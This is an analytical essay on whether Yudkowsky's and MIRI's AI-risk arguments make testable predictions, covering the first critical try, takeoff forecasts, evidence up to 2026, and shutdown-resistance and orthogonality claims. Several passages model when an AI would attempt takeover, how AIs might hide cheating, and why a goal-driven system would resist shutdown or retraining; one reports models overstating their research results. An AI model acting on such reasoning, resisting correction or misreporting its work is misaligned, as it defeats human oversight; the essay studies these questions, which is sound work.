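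Physicists even found a way to experiment beyond the more dangerous threshold. A wartime Los Alamos report, *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, noted that all reactors built until then had relied partly on delayed neutrons, which made them easy to control. In early 1945 Otto Frisch's group dropped a slug of uranium compound through a hole in an assembly that was almost critical. The assembly was prompt critical for a fraction of a second as the slug passed through, and the reaction stopped when the slug fell out the other side.

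Gravity stopped the reaction regardless of how the neutrons behaved. A safe test of a powerful AI would need an equally reliable safeguard, but the AI, unlike the neutrons, might work against it. Yudkowsky made this point in the 2008 chapter when he wrote that no system is secure if it "searches for ways to defeat its own security". In this respect, a powerful AI with bad goals would be harder to test than a reactor.

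### What the argument proves

The reply can be set out as three premises:

1. If AI keeps becoming more capable, some system will be the first that people could not stop if it acted against them.
2. A serious failure of that system would be final, because nobody could undo the damage or try again.
3. Good behaviour by AIs before that point does not guarantee good behaviour after it.

If all three claims are true, nobody can find out by a safe, direct experiment whether the first unstoppable system will behave well, because the experiment would mean running the system, and a bad result would be a catastrophe. Tests of weaker systems are safe, but they do not prove how the unstoppable one will behave. This fully answers anyone who asks to see a superintelligence turn on its makers before believing that one might.

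The premises can still be tested. Researchers can measure how well existing AIs break into computers, earn money or keep running when someone tries to shut them down, which bears on how soon the first premise might come true. They can study how quickly people detect and repair large failures of computer systems, which is evidence about the second. For the third, they can train a small system under one set of conditions and see what it does under another. Kruel had asked for evidence of every kind, and wedrifid's retort was a good reason to refuse only an experiment on the dangerous system itself.

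The premises also don't imply that the first unstoppable system will probably behave badly, because they would all be true even if nearly every AI turned out to have good goals. The institute needed its claims about goal systems to argue that a system nobody can check will probably go wrong.

People often reject the third premise because AIs have behaved well so far. A post on the futurist Anders Sandberg's blog, *Don't Worry*, compares this to early doubts about nuclear energy. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from splitting atoms as "moonshine", and nine years later Fermi's pile was running. Uranium in the ground does not normally sustain a chain reaction, but engineers changed the conditions, for example by slowing the neutrons. Evidence from familiar conditions can mislead people about new ones, but it can do so in either direction, so the example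 gives no reason to think that new conditions will make an AI behave worse.

The word "guarantee" also matters, because tests can be useful evidence without guaranteeing anything. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a new AI has good goals, a 30 per cent chance that it has bad goals and will act on them at once, and a 20 per cent chance that it has bad goals but will behave well until it is powerful. Each safe trial has a one in two chance of exposing the openly bad kind. Ten trials without trouble almost rule out that kind and raise the probability of good goals from 50 to 71 per cent, which leaves a 29 per cent chance of bad goals.

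Another thousand trials of this sort would leave the probability of bad goals at 29 per cent, because an AI with good goals and one that is biding its time would both pass them all. The developer needs a test that could tell the two apart, such as examining the AI's internal workings. If that test exposed half of the AIs that were biding their time and never flagged a good one, a pass would lower the probability from 29 to 17 per cent. The third premise therefore limits only what people can learn from watching an AI behave well, and it is a reason to look for better tests.

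### From the first critical try to "before and after"

Yudkowsky restated the argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which gives more than forty reasons to expect disaster. One of the first is that people must succeed on the "first critical try", the first use of an AI powerful enough that a serious failure would kill everyone. As in his reply to Karnofsky, he thought people could solve the problem if they could keep trying after mistakes.

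The list also applied the third premise to machine learning, which by then dominated the field. Developers who train a model by rewarding good results cannot let it kill everyone and then penalize it. They have to train it in safe conditions and hope that what it learns carries over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky expected that many of the problems would not appear by themselves in weaker systems, but he allowed that researchers who correctly foresaw a problem could try to produce it early and study it in the laboratory. He doubted that they would foresee every problem or that every laboratory solution would still work later. His position still allows for useful experiments before the first critical try.

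The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the first premise in *On "First Critical Tries" in AI Alignment* (2024). He tied the idea to the moment when AIs could take over if they tried, and described several ways a takeover could happen. One AI might be able to take over alone, or a group of AIs might be able to do it by coordinating. Many AIs might also each seize some power without coordinating, over a short or long period, until people had none left.

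These cases call for different precautions. Carlsmith thought people might be able to prevent any single AI from ever being in a position to take over alone, and that they should try. He thought the other cases would be harder to avoid if superhuman AIs were working throughout the economy. The first premise therefore depends partly on what people choose to build and how they divide power, and it could be false for a single system but true for AIs as a group.

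In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it, on the first attempt. They call crossing this gap the greatest difficulty in aligning a superintelligence.

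### Is there time to correct mistakes on the way?

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of a company that works on automating jobs, criticized this passage in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* in November 2025. They question why anyone should expect a sharp line between before and after. They see a long continuum between an agent with no power and one that could easily take over the world. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, because nobody could simply switch the company off, but it could not wipe out humanity either. They expect AIs to spend time in this middle region, where people can notice problems and correct them.

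Their other example is a programme to make people smarter by genetic engineering. After many generations, the enhanced people might easily defeat everyone else. But humanity would have had more than one try at making the programme safe, because it could learn from all the generations in between. The three authors also argue that AI developers have already been learning this way. OpenAI's language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it in later versions.

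Even if AI grows more powerful gradually, some AI will be the first that could win, just as Fermi's k rose gradually and still passed 1. Barnett and his colleagues can accept this. They object that the first such AI will closely resemble the one before it, which people will have studied at length. To answer them, a defender must explain why two similar systems would behave very differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about people who try to enslave young dragons. How quickly the dragons grew up would not matter much, because once they were fully grown they would look at each other, nod, and roast their captors. An AI with a goal its makers would not allow would have a similar reason to behave well while it was weak. The last AI too weak to defeat its makers and the first one able to do so might have the same goals and almost the same abilities, but only the second would have a reason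 to act against them.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* replies that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether growing up slowly would make them safer. The paper is right that the story provides no evidence, but the story does make clear its authors' assumptions that the dragons already want to escape and can wait to do it.

An AI may not be able to wait. Suppose that it has a 20 per cent chance of taking over now and would have a 90 per cent chance in two years, but its developer is likely to replace it before then. If its goals have only a 10 per cent chance of surviving in later systems, waiting gives it a 9 per cent chance of success, so it does better by trying at once. It would fail four times out of five, and the failed attempt would warn people. If its goals have a 60 per cent chance of surviving, waiting gives it a 54 per cent chance of success, so it should stay quiet. Whether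 people get warnings depends partly on how closely each AI's goals resemble those of its successors. Researchers can study that resemblance in the systems they already have.

A warning helps only if people respond to it well. If developers catch an AI cheating and train it until they see no more cheating, they may have removed the behavior or taught the AI to hide it. The improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is good evidence that developers can correct visible faults in systems they still control, but weaker evidence that they can correct faults a capable system has a reason to conceal.

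The continuum also has to last long enough for developers to diagnose problems. Microsoft has been a powerful company for decades, enhanced children would take some twenty years to grow up, and seven years passed between GPT-1 and GPT-5. If an AI crossed the same range in a week, its developers might not have time to diagnose even one problem. On this point the objection depends on the takeoff claims, so it will not reassure anyone who thinks a hard takeoff is likely.

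People could also correct Microsoft more easily than an AI, because its many thousands of employees can resign, talk to journalists or refuse an illegal order. A developer might run thousands of copies of one AI, and if one copy had a bad goal, the others would probably have it too.

Barnett and his colleagues accept the core of the no-experiment reply. They say it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an unfriendly superintelligence that already exists. Their demand for a falsifiable theory applies to earlier, weaker systems, and the three premises don't prevent anyone from meeting it.

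## What the takeoff claims predicted

In two posts during his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said what his theory of takeoff ruled out, before most of these critics had asked. In *Hard Takeoff* (2 December 2008), he explained why he expected an abrupt rise in AI's abilities. He made only "qualitative predictions" and gave no numbers, because he thought real progress would include jumps and bottlenecks that self-improvement would magnify. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* (3 December 2008), he listed what could happen and what "shouldn't happen".

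### Fizzle or explosion

Yudkowsky expected an abrupt rise because of what happens when a process feeds back on itself. Let y be an AI's capability, t the time and m a constant. If programmers whose own abilities never change keep improving the AI at a steady rate, its capability grows in a straight line:

y = mt

If the AI does the improving, and does it better as it becomes more capable, growth is exponential:

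dy/dt = my, which gives y = e^(mt) when y starts at 1

Yudkowsky did not expect real progress to follow either curve neatly. He thought self-improvement would either explode or run out quickly, as each gain led to a smaller one. Growth could continue at a pace people could follow only if returns diminished at just the right rate, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

One reader objected that m can take any value, so no line separates slow growth from fast. This is true of the equation above, but Yudkowsky was thinking of curves with different shapes. A slightly more general equation covers both points:

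dy/dt = m × y^a

If a is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as the AI improves. If a is above 1, the rate rises, and y becomes infinite in a finite time. With y starting at 1 and m at 0.5 per year, the results are:

| Value of a | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 12 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 18 | 1,024 | infinite |

The curves look fairly similar for five years, so smooth growth over a few years does not require unusual luck. Over twenty years, small differences in returns have enormous effects, as Yudkowsky thought. But the shape of a curve does not determine its timescale. If m were 0.5 per hour, the columns would show five, ten and twenty hours instead of years.

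He also expected jumps from other causes. In one example, an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make its planned improvements, so it takes over poorly defended computers on the internet. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power makes it only ten times as fast, the improvements take five years instead of fifty. A few last changes to a mind's design might also bring a large gain, as they perhaps did for humans. Any one of these causes could be enough, so evidence against one does little to refute the forecast.

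Yudkowsky was more specific, expecting the break when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, for example by rewriting the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. An earlier cascade of improvements might carry the AI to that point. This partly defines "sufficiently smart". His claim would be contradicted if an AI could do such research and then improved no faster than before, but not if it stalled before reaching that ability.

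Goetz, a commenter, complained that someone who cannot make quantitative predictions has no grounds for saying that takeoff might last an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky answered that predicting the exact path of the asteroid Apophis is harder than estimating the size of the region it would have to pass through to hit the Earth. Similarly, he thought he could say, without knowing how fast an AI's takeoff would be, that it would fall outside the range of speeds people can follow, though this argument works only if that range is small.

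### A week or a century

A few days later, in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky explained why he thought the range was small. He described a man who was asked by a reporter about his chances in a new Australian lottery. "Fifty-fifty," the man said, because he would either win or not. Only one combination among millions wins, so predicting that he will lose takes no special knowledge. Yudkowsky called such a forecast an antiprediction, the word he later used in his reply to Kruel. The man focused too much on one narrow outcome, and Yudkowsky thought science fiction viewers do the same when they expect aliens to have two arms and a sense of humour.

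He argued that any AI that takes off would probably do so in fewer than 10^15 steps, one after another, or more than 10^19. For a processor that takes two billion steps a second, these limits are:

10^15 / (2 × 10^9) = 500,000 seconds, or about six days

10^19 / (2 × 10^9) = 5 billion seconds, or about 160 years

He added that a takeoff that took more than a century would not matter much, because a faster AI would overtake the slow one. He admitted that this was a naive version of the argument.

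The gap looks narrower on a longer scale. Yudkowsky's scale ran from the Planck time, an extremely short interval used in physics, to the age of the universe. It covers about 61 powers of ten, and the four between his limits make up about 7 per cent of it. But much of that scale consists of times shorter than light takes to cross an atom, and nobody expects an AI to redesign itself that quickly. On a scale from one second to a thousand years, the same four powers of ten make up 38 per cent.

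A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* gave a reason to expect AI to develop on human timescales. People would do all the early work, perhaps for many years, and even a very intelligent AI would depend on them for a while to build its parts. An antiprediction is reliable only if nothing ties the outcome to the familiar case, as nothing ties a lottery draw to a particular ticket. Human labour and factories tie AI development to the human pace, at least until AIs can replace them.

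### What should not happen

Yudkowsky's list is much easier to test than a general forecast of an intelligence explosion. The table gives the outcomes he discussed in 2008, including those he allowed for.

| Outcome | What has to happen first | His verdict | Visible by 2013? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crudely designed AI improves itself up to the level of a very smart human, then stops | An AI does most of its own improvement | Should not happen | No |
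| Programmers push an AI smoothly past a very smart human's level, and it never gains insight into its own workings or explodes | An AI passes that level | Should not happen | No |
| Many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills and grow together, with no single AI more competent than any one human | AIs show common sense within their specialities | Should not happen | Only the trading |
| Programmers push an AI smoothly up to average human ability | An AI approaches that ability | Allowed, but a "hit against me" | No |
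| An AI less intelligent than its makers, but much faster, improves itself into a superintelligence | Each improvement leads to more than one further improvement | Allowed; the main nightmare | No |
| Programmers with deep insight build an AI that changes itself in provably safe ways | A theory of safe self-modification | Allowed; his only route to Friendly AI | No |

Yudkowsky summarised Hanson as expecting an economy of specialised AIs, but warned that he might have misunderstood him. One of Yudkowsky's two reasons for rejecting this view was that human skills draw on many shared abilities. He thought an AI could not replace a human biologist without also being able to learn many other jobs, just as a global economy could not make only toasters.

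His other reason was that AIs with different designs could not easily exchange what they had learned. In 2008, a chess programmer could download a database of games, but not another program's understanding of them. Even two AIs with the same code would form their own concepts of an apple and need a special language to compare them. Improvements, and the further improvements they made possible, would therefore stay inside the AI that made them.

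People could check this claim before any AI reached human ability. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, Yudkowsky was slightly less confident by 2011 because chess programmers had benefited from one another's techniques, but he still held his overall position.

The rest of the list was no use to a critic in 2010. Nobody knew when an AI would reach the levels it mentioned, so nobody could say how long to wait before judging the predictions wrong. The people making the predictions got no feedback either. Someone deciding that year whether to donate could learn very little from these predictions about the institute's judgement.

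The $1,000 bet that LessWrong readers discussed in 2010 had the same drawback. It began in the comments on Yudkowsky's post about antipredictions, where a commenter called Unknown predicted that a careless team would build a superintelligent AI and the world would not end. Yudkowsky offered to take $10 immediately and pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if this happened. Unknown sent the $10 to the institute.

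Ignoring interest, the bet was worth taking if Yudkowsky thought he had less than a 1 per cent chance of having to pay. If he could invest the $10 for thirty years at 3 per cent above inflation, it would grow to about $24, and the limit would rise to 2.4 per cent. He would also owe nothing if nobody built such an AI in time to settle the bet. If he put the chance of that at one half, he must have given the world less than a 5 per cent chance of surviving one. His terms show that he was confident, but the bet can only prove him wrong, because nobody would be alive to settle it if he were right.

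### Why the institute would not give dates

A date would have given critics something to check, but the institute doubted that anybody could give a good one. Two of its researchers collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed them in *How We're Predicting AI* and found that experts' dates often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34 per cent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 (39 per cent).

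The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Twenty years is near enough to make a researcher's work seem important but far enough that the researcher may retire before then. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

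Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had mistakenly separated experts from non-experts using a spreadsheet column that recorded how people had reached their predictions. Kurzweil and four AI researchers appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, acknowledged the error and noted that Grace had found it because the data were public.

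Armstrong then sorted the predictions again and found that 54 per cent of those by AGI researchers put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 per cent of those by other AI researchers and 13 per cent of those by people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. The predictions still vary widely, which is a good reason to distrust any single date.

Armstrong and Sotala also explained why dates are hard to predict. People can estimate how long a video game will take to make because they know what work it needs, but they cannot estimate when somebody will have an unknown idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a then unproved conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Its age suggested to them that a proof was probably not close. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in November 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude.

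In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec predicted supercomputers as powerful as he estimated the brain to be. They arrived in 2008, several years earlier than he predicted, but without the human-level AI he had expected. In 2013 Yudkowsky used this case to argue that nobody could predict even the right decade for AI. Yudkowsky's median estimate was forty-five years earlier than Shulman's, though both men gave very wide ranges.

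Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, had been less cautious when he was younger. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes an essay he last updated in 1999, when he was about twenty. In it he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and feared that people would destroy themselves with it unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he expected the institute's own AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

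Garfinkel admits he chose these examples because they were bad. Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote up to 2001, and he called the later forecast only a guess that depended heavily on funding. The examples are still relevant because people sometimes ask others to trust his judgement about technology. He may have sensibly learned from these failures when he refused to give dates in 2008, but the refusal also protected him from another failure.

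### Evidence from brains and evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky tried to bring the forecast closer to evidence that already existed. He asked how much further improvement an AI could get by reinvesting its intelligence in itself. He borrowed the factor k from nuclear physics to describe three possible answers:

- If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. People might build an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it would find so little left to discover that it was not worth the cost.
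- If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. Yudkowsky thought this was roughly Hanson's view.
- If k is far above 1, a single AI can improve itself enormously without waiting for anybody to build new chip factories.

An AI's self-improvement would fizzle if intelligence grew with the logarithm of the work put into it. An AI that puts in w units of work would gain log(w), and adding that gain to its next effort would give it log(w + log(w)). If w is a million, the result rises only from 13.81551 to 13.81552.

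As in his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky thought that human evolution was evidence against this. If each step in intelligence had needed exponentially more selection, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* might have taken ten times as long as the one from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. He also pointed out that farming, science and computers had brought large returns even though their inventors could not use them to enlarge or speed up their own brains. He expected an AI's growth to be much steeper because it could make such changes to itself.

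These arguments make a fizzle below human level less likely, and they rest on evidence available in 2013. They help less in choosing between the other two answers. Evolution shows that brains could keep improving for millions of years, but it doesn't show how quickly an AI would find its next improvement or whether other projects could copy it.

Yudkowsky also discussed how capable an AI would have to be to start an intelligence explosion. Natural selection, which has no foresight, produced humans after trying perhaps 10^30 to 10^40 organisms. He therefore thought an AI might start an explosion while still worse at computer science than people, if it could test many more ideas. His upper limit was an AI as good as von Neumann but much faster, exploring more of computer science than any human team ever had. He reasoned that if that AI could not build something better than itself, people could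 not either. His median estimate was well below this limit.

AI researchers regularly try new combinations of intelligence and brute force, and none had caused an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky mentioned Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that something will happen on the next trial if it has not happened in n trials. After 98 trials without an explosion, the chance of one on the next trial is 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one in the next 99 is 50 per cent. The rule gives the same odds to any event that has not happened in 98 trials, so it is a reason to be uncertain about an explosion but not evidence that one will happen.

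He proposed that each side state its theory as growth curves, so that researchers could compare the theories and, if possible, combine them into one forecast. He expected a few rough yes-or-no answers and thought that "AI go FOOM" would be one of them. He did not expect to learn when AGI would arrive, or what an AI project would look like just before an intelligence explosion.

Critics would have found that warning sign especially useful. Yudkowsky also left open whether human researchers might bring an AI to human level before it had improved itself much. In 2008 he had said this outcome would count against him.

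### AlphaGo Zero and the mathematics olympiad

The first widely discussed test came in October 2017, when Google's AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself and became superhuman in three days on four of Google's specialised chips. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted it as evidence against Hanson. As he understood Hanson, the need for knowledge built up over many years was supposed to prevent rapid gains, but this program played better without using centuries of human knowledge of Go. A single laboratory had pulled ahead with a simple design. Within two years, Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to far surpassing them, without redesigning themselves.

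Yudkowsky accepted that Go is a closed game that lets a program create its own practice. He suggested that Hanson's side might now have to assume that the wider world contains facts that even a very fast AI could learn only slowly. If so, he wanted them to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it. Hanson replied that AI had often progressed quickly on narrow tasks, and that he was asking whether one small system could overtake the rest of the world at a range of tasks as broad as the world economy.

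Yudkowsky also admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against such fast progress. A surprising result can still favour one theory over another. If his theory gave this result a probability of 10 per cent and Hanson's gave it 2 per cent, the likelihood ratio would be 5 in favour of Yudkowsky's. But neither had published a figure beforehand, so readers must judge afterwards how surprised each should have been. Later language models also relied heavily on human knowledge, because developers trained them on enormous quantities of human writing.

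Yudkowsky did give a figure in his next major debate. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano became the leading defender of gradual takeoff. In 2018 Christiano predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. In 2021 he and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement they could settle sooner and gave forecasts for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano put the chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal by 2025 below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at at least 16 per cent.

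In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Both forecasters had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it at least twice the probability that the other had. Someone who had thought them equally reliable on such questions should now favour him by at least two to one. The result is evidence that AI progresses quickly, but not that AIs improve themselves. Nor is it evidence that one project leaves the others behind, since two companies reached the same score within days of each other.

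### General models with shared designs

As of December 2026, Yudkowsky's toaster argument looks strong. A single leading model can write software, translate, discuss a medical diagnosis and prove theorems, and developers often start with a general model even when they want a specialised product. No developer has reached human performance in one profession after another by building a separate system for each.

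Yudkowsky's claim that improvements would stay inside one AI has done much worse. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* goes through the debate's predictions and asks whose followers would have been more surprised by later events. Hanson had expected AI designs to converge as the technology matured, just as car makers gave up steam. Most of the field did settle on neural networks, and largely on the transformer. A better transformer can help with speech and images as well as text. Developers reuse networks that others have trained, and can sometimes combine two versions of a model by averaging their internal numbers.

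Companies also release some models for anybody to download and adapt. The best of these open models are some months behind the best closed ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, and none has gained anything like the lead Yudkowsky expected for a project that took off.

Yudkowsky had said that this sharing would be technically difficult and would probably become harder as AIs grew more sophisticated, but it became easier. His defenders can answer that people do most of the sharing, and that companies keep their best weights secret. An AI that made a great discovery about its own design might also keep it secret. These are fair points about the future, but they don't address the technical difficulty he predicted.

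This failure weakens the case for a single winner more than the case for danger. In 2008, Yudkowsky also considered a world in which AIs freely traded improvements. He compared humans in that world to a country in which nobody can invest, and thought they would still fall behind because nobody could install the improvements in a biological brain.

The reviewer gave Yudkowsky credit for two other predictions. Yudkowsky expected little from Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts that Hanson thought promising. He also expected AI to arrive before computer copies of human brains, while Hanson thought the copies were slightly more likely to come first. Overall, the reviewer thought Hanson had done a little better.

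### How much computing power

The review also favored Hanson's view on computing power, but the evidence has since become more mixed. Yudkowsky had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as smart as a human. Garfinkel quotes his 2011 description of a small team that goes into a basement with a few new insights and comes out with an AI that can reprogram itself. The modern AI boom instead began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network much larger than its makers could have trained without graphics chips. For most of the following decade, developers got better results by using far more computing power.

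In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave some support to Yudkowsky's emphasis on ideas. He wrote that better algorithms had dominated capability growth in recent years, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

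Even that is far from a basement project. A 2008 desktop doing 50 billion operations a second would take about 63 million years to do 10^26. Training takes far more computing than running the finished model, so this does not refute the guess about running a mind on a desktop. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If this continued for ten years, the same desktop could do the equivalent training in about a year. Yudkowsky may therefore be right that intelligence needs little hardware, but developers have used an enormous amount to get this far.

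### Smooth progress and automated research

Overall, AI has improved over many years and many models, with people directing the work, though scores on single tests can jump suddenly. According to ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, leading models scored under 1 per cent in March 2026, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard version in November. These jumps did not give one company control of the economy, and they came from models that people trained, not from an AI that rewrote itself overnight.

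This is close to the outcome that Yudkowsky considered possible but counted as evidence against his view. He supposed that such an AI might already be using so much hardware that it could not set off an intelligence explosion simply by adding a hundred times more. If he had given this path a probability of 20 per cent and Hanson 60 per cent, the likelihood ratio would be 3 to 1 in Hanson's favour. Yudkowsky gave no figure, but "less likely" implies that this outcome should somewhat lower confidence in his theory. He has since said that AI scaled and generalised faster and earlier than he had argued in 2008. This is evidence for rapid progress, but people were driving that progress.

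The takeoff claims ruled out an AI that passes the level of a very smart human and still improves smoothly. A critic can argue that this has happened in mathematics, citing work on the Riemann hypothesis, where Alpöge guided the early approach but reported that Claude was far ahead near the end. A defender can reply that Yudkowsky tied the intelligence explosion to AI theory, so skill in mathematics is not enough.

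His textbook example is inconclusive. Today's models could write a competent new edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, but he gave writing one as an example of doing AI theory as researchers do, which presumably includes finding the ideas that go into such a book.

AIs already write most of the leading laboratories' code and do a growing share of their research, but recent studies suggest that they are much weaker at coming up with new ideas. Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 2 per cent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method and still did not fully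 solve the task.

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. These studies suggest that AIs had not yet met Yudkowsky's condition, at least without human help. The fact that no explosion had happened by December 2026 is therefore weak evidence against his prediction about AIs that do meet it.

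In 2013 Yudkowsky thought it quite possible that an intelligence explosion could start early, from an AI that is worse at research than its makers but tries far more ideas. He listed the probability of this as an open question. Developers have since built many AIs that work faster than people and can run thousands of experiments, and none has started an intelligence explosion. This is stronger evidence against an early explosion than against one that starts much later.

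His explanation of Engelbart's failure suggests why the last part of the work might matter most. Suppose that AIs do a share s of AI research almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

If AIs do half the work, research goes twice as fast. If they do 90 per cent, it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent, a hundred times. A steady rise in automation could therefore speed up research modestly for years and then very greatly near the end. Hanson's side can answer that experiments take time even without people, and that the last few per cent of the work may be the hardest to automate.

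In later comments, Yudkowsky is less sure about AIs near von Neumann's level, but he still strongly predicts an intelligence explosion from one well above it. This prediction will have failed if AIs take over all AI research, including choosing which ideas to pursue, and progress then continues for years at its old pace.

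## What the goal-system claims predicted

The institute's claims about goals looked easier to test than its forecasts of speed, because a machine can pursue a goal long before it is dangerous. If powerful AIs were likely to resist their owners or pursue the wrong goals, weaker ones might show early signs of the same behaviour. A critic in 2010 could reasonably ask which signs to look for.

### A chess robot and its off switch

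MIRI's thesis of convergent instrumental goals draws on *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AIs of any design would tend to improve and protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The paper appeared in February 2008 in a conference volume that Goertzel co-edited.

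Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008, explains why a robot whose only goal is to play chess would cause trouble. It can't play chess if somebody switches it off, so it will try to prevent that. More computers would help it play better, so it will try to get them. If somebody gives it a different goal, it will play less chess, so it will protect the goal it has. None of this requires fear or greed. Omohundro's later paper *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot would want money for chess books and tutors, and that an AI might spread copies of itself over a wide area for safety.

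By 2008 chess programs could beat the best human players, and none had tried to stop anyone from switching it off. This does not refute Omohundro, who was writing about "sufficiently powerful" systems. A chess program knows only the board, so it cannot consider its off switch. But his argument does make it possible to say what a system needs before it should resist:

- a goal that it can achieve better by continuing to run
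- a model of the world that includes the switch and what the switch does
- some action that would prevent the shutdown
- more to gain than to lose by taking that action
- no design feature or training that counteracts the tendency

The fourth condition can be written as a formula. Let p be the chance that somebody switches the robot off, n the number of games it would otherwise go on to win, s the chance that resistance works and c the number of wins that resisting costs. The robot should resist if

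p × s × n > c

Suppose that p is 10 per cent, s is 50 per cent and c is 20 games. A robot with 1,000 wins ahead gains 50 by resisting and should do so, but one with 100 wins ahead gains only 5 and should let the shutdown happen. Resistance should therefore become more common as the amount of unfinished work grows. The wording of the goal also matters, because a robot that cares about the share of games it wins, rather than the number, gains nothing by playing longer.

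Programmers could have built a toy version of this in 2010, with a simulated robot and switch. It would have confirmed little beyond the arithmetic, because the programmers would have supplied the goal and the knowledge of the switch. Nobody could yet check whether useful AIs would acquire all five features without anyone intending it.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that, other things being equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise that survival or resources would help it. The drives should therefore appear more often as AIs with similar goals and training become more capable. He also thought that protecting goals was in a sense more basic than survival, because software can copy itself. An AI might let an operator delete one copy but resist retraining, so researchers who tested only the off switch could miss that resistance.

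Omohundro and Bostrom both listed exceptions. Omohundro said an AI might delete part of its goals to save storage space or, in a case he credited to Shulman, adopt a taste for revenge and reveal it to deter attackers. Bostrom added that an AI might change its goals to win the trust of partners. An advanced AI that readily accepted a new goal without any of these reasons would count against the claim.

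*Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, allows that a young AI might act too early if it expects its developers to soon rewrite it or shut it down, so people should expect to see some failed attempts.

### High intelligence with almost any goal

Bostrom's 2012 paper also contains the best-known wording of the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could "in principle" be combined with almost any final goal. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

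He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. This definition answers the objection that a truly rational being would see what is right and do it. Even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent might be excellent at planning and still be unable to understand them.

The thesis rules out a level of planning skill above which all agents must have decent goals. For weaker systems, it implies that people can build two programs with the same abilities and opposite aims. Anyone could have checked this in 2010 by reversing the sign of a chess program's score, so that it searched just as deeply for ways to lose, but the result would have been no surprise. A harder test would be to train general-purpose AIs towards harmful goals and see whether they always became worse at planning.

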